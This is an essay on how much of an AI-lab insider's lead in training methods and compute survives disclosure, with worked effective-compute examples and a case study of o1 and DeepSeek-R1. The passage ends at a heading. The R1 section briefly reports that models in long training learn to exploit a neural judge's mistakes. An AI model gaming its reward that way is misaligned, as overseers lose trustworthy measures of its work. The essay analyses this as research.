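# Which insider AI advantages survive disclosure: training methods and compute

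## What an insider's lead consists of and what disclosure gives away

Frontier AI labs are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab has a new model before it sells access to it, and usually keeps secret how it made the model. Until the lab sells access, an insider (a person or small group inside the lab, or an official with authority over it) can use AI that nobody else can. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists such exclusive access among the factors that could let a few people seize power, which is one reason it matters how long the access lasts. If a small group in a lab had this access and the group's methods became known, what advantage would it keep?

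Whether an insider's lead survives disclosure depends on what the lead consists of. A competitor can learn some parts of it, such as a training method, in an afternoon, but would still have to acquire others, such as data centers full of chips.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

Developing a large language model starts with pretraining. A program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it guess at each step what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. Researchers track progress by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

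After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into something people will pay for. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to Kaplan, this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

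When training ends, the lab has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Running the model, which is called inference, also takes chips, and a thousand copies working at once need roughly a thousand times the chip time of one.

Most spending on research compute comes before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the runs that produced released models. The rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training data and training unreleased models. Using stock-market filings from two Chinese companies, they estimated the final runs' share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. These shares of spending somewhat understate the final runs' share of computation, because experiments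 leave chips idle more often.

### What rivals can copy, buy or only build up

The recipe is the knowledge a lab needs to repeat a training result: the algorithms, settings, choice of data and order of steps. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, sorts this knowledge by the stage it serves. Some of it, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning text, improves pretraining. Some improves post-training, and some makes a finished model cheaper or better to run.

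Anyone who gets hold of a training recipe can copy it, but recipes vary greatly in length. A tuning trick may fit into a couple of sentences, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. The most valuable ideas are not always the longest. The attention mechanism of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is so compact that participants in the RAND workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

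A rival could steal a lab's dataset by copying the files, or commission a similar one if it has the money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. That includes reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch's newsletter suggests that better data, more than better algorithms, may account for most of the efficiency gains that people call algorithmic progress. If so, a rival who learned a lab's algorithms but nothing about its data would lack most of what produced those gains.

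The weights are the worst thing to lose because they embody the compute, the data and the algorithms together. The essay series Situational Awareness calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server", and whoever copies that file gets the model without having to train it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Those models are old, and the figures now look small.

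Compute, meaning chips and the running time on them, can't be copied, though it is for sale. The leading labs mostly rent theirs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But buyers have to wait for chips, buildings and electricity, and even these two companies took years to expand. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

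A rival can rent a fair amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half. SpaceX, whose own lab probably ranked last of the five, has begun renting some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. A compute lead is more durable than a secret, but it can still be lost, and a lab that rents its chips keeps them only as long as their owners and its own creditors agree.

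How a lab uses its chips matters as much as how many it has, because the same hardware does three jobs. Training compute produces the model. Experiment compute is used to find the training recipe. Inference compute determines how many copies of the finished model can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. According to Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spends a larger share on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Shane Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

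Disclosure affects these uses very differently. A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments that failed. On the OpenAI figures for 2024, that could cut a $5 billion research bill to nearer $500 million. This is an upper bound on the saving, since even a well-informed rival has to run some tests of its own. If the effect were strong, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is barely larger, and Denain and Wu draw no strong conclusion from three companies. The insider's lab cannot recover what it spent on the search, but it still has the chips and can use them to look for the next recipe.

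### Three kinds of disclosure

Outsiders can learn that a capability exists, learn how to produce it, or get the capability itself. People often call all three "leaks", but their consequences are quite different.

The easiest thing for outsiders to learn is that a capability exists, because a product launch or a published test score reveals it. This knowledge is still valuable, because a research team that knows something is possible can concentrate on how to do it. Sometimes the product also reveals part of the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no trace in the model's behaviour.

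A rival that learns a lab's training recipe can use it to build its own models. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. If a competitor had stolen the core of that method before its inventors published it, the competitor could have made every model it trained from then on much more usable, provided it had the compute, data and engineers to train models worth improving, but it would not have gained a new model to run immediately. Recipes become known when labs publish them, when somebody leaks or steals them, when staff change employers, when outsiders infer them from a product, or when another team discovers the same thing independently.

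Rivals can steal a lab's secrets, but even perfect security would not stop them from thinking of the same things. The RAND study counts 44 ways of attacking a lab's secrets, and its experts rated the human ones, including careless talk, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a secret. But Helen Toner (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, because Chinese engineers are "genuinely innovative".

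Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, but mostly does not learn how it was trained. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else", unless the lab trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could question the model about them. Stolen training methods can be used for several generations of models, so they stay useful longer than a stolen model does. The thief also needs compute to run the model. An insider whose weights have leaked no longer has exclusive access to the model, but may still be able to run far more copies of it than anyone else.

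"Disclosure" without qualification will mean disclosure of the recipe, the case where it is least obvious how much of the lead survives. A bare announcement leaves the insider with nearly everything, and stolen weights give away the model at once. How much of the lead a published recipe takes away depends on how much of it came from method and how much from compute.

### The arithmetic of a lead

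Researchers put methods and chips on one scale by asking how much compute a better method saves. Jack Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the compute-equivalent gain: the compute that a baseline model needed, divided by the compute that an equally good model needs with the new method. If the old way takes 10^25 arithmetic operations to reach a certain score and the new way takes 10^24, the gain is 10. The formula that Epoch AI gives for effective compute follows directly:

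effective compute = efficiency of the methods × physical compute

Suppose a lab has a secret method worth 10x and three times as many chips as its nearest rival. The threefold figure is realistic, since Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 have OpenAI using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI 615,000, a ratio of 2.8. Setting the rival's chips and methods at 1 each gives the following.

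| Situation | Insider's lab | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method secret | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 30x |
| Method published | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3x |
| Method secret, rival triples its chips | 10 × 3 = 30 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10x |

In this example, publication removes most of the lead because it eliminates the tenfold advantage in method, though the threefold advantage remains.

Even an undisclosed method loses its advantage over time, because rivals keep improving their own. Anson Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that pace, a rival makes up a tenfold gap in about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6). An older estimate, for language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year.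 At that slower pace, the rival needs about 2.1 years.

Both figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to 50x a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year, which would shorten the wait to between seven and ten months.

These times measure the lag, which is how long a rival will take to reach the level the insider's lab is at today. They don't measure how long the rival will take to catch up, because the lab may also improve. If it improves at the same pace as everyone else, it will still be ten times ahead in 1.3 years, and the rival will still be 1.3 years behind.

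Rivals add chips as well as ideas, which shortens the lag. The RAND study estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year. With methods also improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows thirtyfold, so the whole 30x lead equals one year of progress. The 3x that remains after publication is worth about four months. Publication therefore shortens this lab's head start by about eight months, though this is a rough estimate based on rough growth rates.

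The example depends on two assumptions, either of which could fail. One is that the method gives every lab the same 10x gain. Ho and colleagues assume that gains do not vary with the amount of compute, but say they lacked the data to test this. Some methods give larger gains when a lab uses more compute. If the method gave the large lab a 10x gain but its smaller rival only 6x, the large lab would keep part of the method's advantage after publication. Its lead would be 30 to 6, or 5x, instead of the 3x that equal gains would leave.

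The formula's other assumption is that a rival can use the method the day it hears of it. In practice, the rival has to rewrite code, gather data, find people who understand the method and wait for a training run to finish. The formula omits these delays, which add to the lag. It also covers only training, so it doesn't account for the difference between two labs with equally good models when one can run ten times as many copies.

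### When a lead ends, shrinks or survives

Disclosing the recipe ends a lead if rivals can then match the capability with compute they already have or can quickly rent. For example, if a lab has a 10x method but no more chips than anyone else, publishing the method reduces its advantage from 10x to 1x. The lead shrinks if rivals get much closer but still lack something the recipe doesn't supply, as when 30x falls to 3x. It survives if knowing the recipe makes little difference, either because everyone already knew the method or because nobody else has enough compute to use it. In the second case the capability is compute-bound, meaning that a rival with full instructions still needs a large amount of compute to match it.

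Each verdict needs a date because compute budgets are tripling or quadrupling every year. A capability that only one lab can afford in January may be affordable for several by the following winter, so a lead that survives disclosure may still disappear when other labs receive their next chips.

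## The Transformer: a published method whose gain grows with compute

In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer architecture. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister company, published what is now called the Chinchilla rule, which divides a training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Anyone could learn both methods by reading the papers. The evidence suggests that this didn't put developers on equal terms, because the methods most helped those who already had the most compute.

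Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, an operation called self-attention. Long texts take much more computation, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. But chips can make the comparisons in parallel, as Sanderson and colleagues explain, while an LSTM has to finish each word before it starts the next. The Transformer therefore suited people with many chips.

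The Chinchilla rule corrected earlier advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and using 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. It demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but only a quarter of the text.

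### Gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a fixed number. If the old method needs C operations to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C/f(C). A method is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with compute. In that case, one measurement on a small model is a poor guide to the method's gain on a large one.

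The team, mostly at MIT, started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the differences were small. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44x, a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) 1.67x, and an improved normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range, 1.87x. Four changes that came after the original Transformer gave 1.33x together, well below the 3.55x predicted by the usual assumption that gains multiply.

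Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and found that loss fell faster with compute for the Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending both curves to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77x. A Transformer without the later improvements scaled almost as well as the modern version, so the steeper curve came from the basic architecture.

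They also extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and reconstructed a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360x. The switch to Transformers contributed 352x, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x, and everything else they counted 2.6x. Because these factors multiply, credit for the gain is best divided on a log scale. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose value depends on compute, then account for 88% of it (log(352 × 3.7) / log 3,360).

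### What a small rival gets from the same paper

The published fits are simple enough to work through by hand:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

The 1.9 is loss that no model can eliminate, because nobody can predict text perfectly. To find the gain, give the LSTM C operations and the Transformer C/f(C), and require the same loss from both:

39.7 × C^−0.067 = 86.2 × (C / f(C))^−0.093

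f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9. The results below are about 15% lower than the team's own figures because the published coefficients are rounded.

| LSTM run (operations) | Gain from the Transformer | Transformer run that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7x | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 26x | 3.9 × 10^16 |
| 10^20 | 94x | 1.1 × 10^18 |
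| 10^22 | 340x | 3.0 × 10^19 |

Suppose a university group with a budget of 10^18 operations and a company with 10^22 read the 2017 paper on the same day. The group can now reproduce its best LSTM with 1/26 of the compute, and the company can reproduce its own with 1/340. If both put their whole budgets into Transformers, the group still needs 10,000 times its compute to match the company, as it did when both trained LSTMs. But the gap widens to roughly 360,000x when measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match the two Transformers.

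Suppose the company had kept the Transformer to itself. The group would have been behind by a factor of 10,000 in compute and a further factor of 26 in method. A leak would have removed the factor of 26 but left the group just as far behind in compute.

A rival with as many chips as the company would have gained far more from the same leak. To match the company's 10^22-operation Transformer with LSTMs, it would have needed about 3 × 10^25 operations, over 3,000 times what it had. Once it knew the method, it could have caught up with a single training run. The 3,000-fold figure is far outside the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the reasoning holds for any method whose gain rises with compute. Disclosure helps rivals most when they already have the hardware, so an insider's lead over those rivals is most at risk.

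The Chinchilla rule takes only a sentence to state, but its gain also grows with compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to it was worth about 1.2x at 10^20 operations and about 7x at 10^23. A university lab could have ignored it without much harm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that the mistake the rule corrected survived until 2022 partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became enormous, and exposing it took a number of very large runs.

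Because of scale dependence, a lab with a fixed compute budget that relies on published methods catches up more slowly than a threefold yearly improvement in methods would suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the MIT team's figures, estimates that if compute stays at 10^18 operations, the compute needed for a given result halves about every 13 months instead of about every 7. At the slower rate, a rival takes about 3.6 years to make up a tenfold gap, compared with 2.1 years at threefold a year. Nearly all of even this slower improvement comes from the Transformer, which rivals can adopt only once.

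The choice of baseline also creates an illusion of progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, because training budgets grow each year, an unchanged Transformer design appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A developer who already uses Transformers gets none of that 63% without buying more chips.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more hopeful about small developers. It accepts that scale-dependent methods give bigger multipliers to developers with more compute, but argues that smaller ones still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress keeps spreading through the whole field. That may well be right, but an insider trying to exploit a lead would probably be working over months or a few years.

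### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which came out the same year as the Transformer. The fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations, and the reconstruction for 2023 uses a million times that much compute, so small errors in the fit grow. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, so that pattern is more secure than any particular multiple. The multiples have also changed as the paper was revised. Forethought, working from an earlier version, gives 91x for 2017, while the latest version gives 77x.

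The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM can perform. Hardly anyone has studied how to tune LSTMs at increasing scale, whereas labs spent years learning to tune Transformers that way. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap.

Another complaint is that the paper left too much out. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the February essay, objects that the paper tested six of more than 40 innovations, and lists many that DeepSeek and other recent developers have used. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and that most of the list came later. That is a fair defence, but it also means we can't use the 88% figure to judge how much of the progress since 2023 depends on scale.

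A larger omission is data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they couldn't detect gains from choosing better text. In September 2026, other researchers combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations per run. At that budget, better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better recipes 3.7x. Every recipe already used a Transformer, so the modest gain from recipes fits the MIT finding that later refinements added little at small scale. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 experiments scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of measuring loss.

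This would be good for small rivals, since the datasets were public and they could have had the full 12x gain. Some of that gain may disappear at larger scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large one can still benefit from mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering the data at all is best. None of this covers text and practice tasks that labs commission privately.

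### Mixture-of-experts models and smaller changes

To see whether the Transformer is a special case, Sanderson and colleagues sorted well-known innovations into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at low and high compute. Compute-dependent advances do little or even hurt performance at low compute, but help more as compute grows. From published results, they estimated gains for two compute-dependent advances, 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts models. The compute-independent advances each gave a gain of less than 2x.

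They then trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at two sizes. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

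The two attention methods, which Sanderson and colleagues call compute-dependent, did better in the larger model but still didn't help. More surprisingly, the changes that supposedly work equally well at any scale lost nearly half their combined value when the model roughly doubled in size (last row). With only two sizes, either pattern could be due to chance.

Critics also objected that training loss doesn't capture the benefit of multi-query attention, which is meant to help a finished model run more efficiently. It lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored information, which reduces memory use. In the original 2019 experiments, it made generating text about twelve times faster but left training speed almost unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues reply that they are classifying only its effect on training. Even for training, going from harmful to roughly neutral is weak evidence of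 a gain that grows with compute.

Mixture-of-experts models provide much better evidence. Such a model replaces some of the Transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can therefore hold far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier literature, count this as a fixed gain of 2x. Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models and found that the gain over an ordinary Transformer rises with compute (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 operations. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion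 tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) report even higher numbers: 20x at 10^20 operations and more than 40x beyond 10^25, though the second figure is for a scale far beyond their largest experiment. Clark and colleagues had instead concluded in 2022 that the advantage vanishes as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training text. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which left the biggest models short of data. The advantage grows when larger models get more text.

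At the smallest sizes, the method can make models worse. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models using 10 or 20 million parameters at a time did worse than ordinary models when trained on the standard amount of text. The smaller models needed 20 times as much text to move ahead, and the larger ones needed 5 times as much. A group with a tiny budget could have tried the method, seen it fail and abandoned it.

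Researchers still disagree about whether the gain always rises with compute, and how steeply. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mostly changes a constant in the scaling formula, not the exponent, so large and small developers would benefit about equally. But a result of 7x in a direct test is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2x. If the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on scale, as it does for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, then 88% probably underestimates the scale-dependent share.

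### Cheap to find, expensive to use

Perhaps only large labs can discover a method that helps mainly at large scale. Josephson drew roughly this conclusion from his work with Sanderson. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argued that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and he applied this to whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

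The Transformer's history counts against the first half of that claim. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. All the models in the Transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a standard recent AI chip, could repeat the work in about a day. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some of those required a big cluster for a short time. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s.

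Josephson reasonably answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can use hundreds of H100s. That is enough for researchers to notice a method that looks useless on eight, and to measure how its value changes with scale before committing to a full run. Barnett finds some support for this: among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical one will need 10^24 operations by 2028, about 25,000 times the Transformer's total.

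A secret like the Transformer is risky for an insider to rely on, because a team with modest compute could discover it independently, and a rival with far more compute could then use it at full scale. The Chinchilla rule was much harder to find. DeepMind's experiments took about 10^23 operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the Transformer's. Few outsiders could have repeated them at the time, but the rule fits into one sentence, so a single employee could have leaked it.

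Barnett's figures come from successful, published work, so they leave out failed experiments and everything labs have kept private. They also cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, but nobody has yet measured an f(C) for it.

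## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a secret training method reproduced in four months

Google published the Transformer, but OpenAI tried to keep its most important advance of 2024 secret. On 12 September it announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model to do this. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published a paper describing the method 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, along with R1, a model that was about as good at maths as o1.

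DeepSeek already had a strong language model, and training it had cost far more than adding the new method did. US agencies say that DeepSeek also took data from American models. If rivals needed such a model or such data to catch OpenAI, knowing the method would not have been enough.

### What OpenAI announced and what it withheld

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's scores on the AIME, an exam for the best high-school maths students in the United States. One chart showed the score rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the trained model spent longer on each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 exam, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9%.

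o1's score rose further with repeated attempts, to 83% when taking the most common of 64 answers and 93% when using a scoring program to pick the best of 1,000. Two people with the same model could therefore get quite different results, depending on how many chips they had to run it on. GPT-4o's score rose only from 9% to 13% with 64 attempts, so a rival could not have made up for the missing method just by running an ordinary model more often.

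OpenAI described the method as a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that made efficient use of data. It gave no details of the algorithm, the practice questions or the underlying model. It also hid the model's raw reasoning, except on a few sample problems, and showed users a summary instead. One reason was safety, because OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation and so did not want to train the model to make it presentable. It also did not want users to see the unpolished version. Another reason it listed was "competitive advantage". Anyone who collected enough of the raw reasoning could have trained another model to imitate it.

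Competitors still learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning and that more compute improved it. Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what it had done, and researchers came up with several competing theories. DeepSeek reports that it tried scoring every step of a solution, and also tried a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. Neither succeeded, and the method that worked was simpler than both.

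### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September, with more detail on data and costs.

The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. "Base" means that the model had only been pretrained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That data included a great deal of maths and code, and the model could occasionally solve a hard problem. The team first used it to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate.

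DeepSeek used only practice questions whose answers a program could check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, while code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and final answer in separately marked places. The set had about 80,000 reasoning questions in maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because the team found it too hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

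Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with rewarding a chatbot for text that people like, which is a matter of taste. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that a model in long training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes. The method therefore suits maths and programming much better than, say, persuasive writing.

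To turn the rewards into training, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

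Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Another common definition of the standard deviation divides by G − 1 instead of G, and gives +1.5 and −0.5. Either way, training makes the correct answer more likely and the three wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The algorithm limits how much any one update can change the model, and applies a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

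If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore only strengthen what the base model sometimes gets right already. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers, and its model solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems at the start of training. If it had that chance on every problem, 93% of its groups would contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.844^16). For a weaker model with a 1% chance, only 15% of groups would, and the computation for the other groups would be wasted. These percentages are illustrative, since actual problems vary in difficulty, but they show why the starting model matters so much.

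GRPO was less important. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the two on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse at its default settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. PPO had been public since 2017, so a rival without GRPO could probably have got most of the same benefit by using more memory and computation.

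### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Each training step used 512 answers, or about 5.3 million in total. Nobody had told the model to write at length, but its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became several times more common.

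But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often another AI model rates a model's general-purpose answers above a competitor's.

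| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| After fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected answers | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after more reinforcement learning, partly on general requests) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

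The extra stages hardly improved the model's maths, and mostly made an already good problem-solver more pleasant to use as an assistant. DeepSeek's ordinary version of V3, built on the same base, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, so the new post-training roughly doubled the score without more pretraining.

By then OpenAI had a December version of o1, which scored 79.2%, and R1 was level with it. On the 2025 exam, which came out too late to have leaked into R1's training data, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%. R1 was further behind on some other tests. It correctly answered 30% of the short factual questions on SimpleQA, against 47% for o1, and did worse on one of two software-engineering tests. Practice at reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned, so the SimpleQA gap probably comes from pretraining. DeepSeek attributes the software result to having done little reinforcement learning on that kind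 of task.

### The cheap stage and the expensive one

DeepSeek first published the cost of the reinforcement learning in September 2025. It had used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Producing the examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $294,000.

The base model had cost 19 times as much. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) reports DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments. Taboga adds that these costs are mostly self-reported and that later analyses have questioned them.

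The research that the figures leave out may have cost more than everything they include. For example, DeepSeek had first tested the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters, and had tried the approaches described above that failed. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used between a tenth and a quarter of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, its total would be between $25 million and $60 million. This is a crude guess, but a better guide than $294,000 to what a newcomer would have needed to spend to do the same work unaided.

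R1 showed that one late stage of training could be cheap for a company that had already paid for the earlier stages. Many investors took it as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia's share price fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, though companies were also reporting earnings at the time. According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not fall in the following year and a half.

### The recipe against the answers

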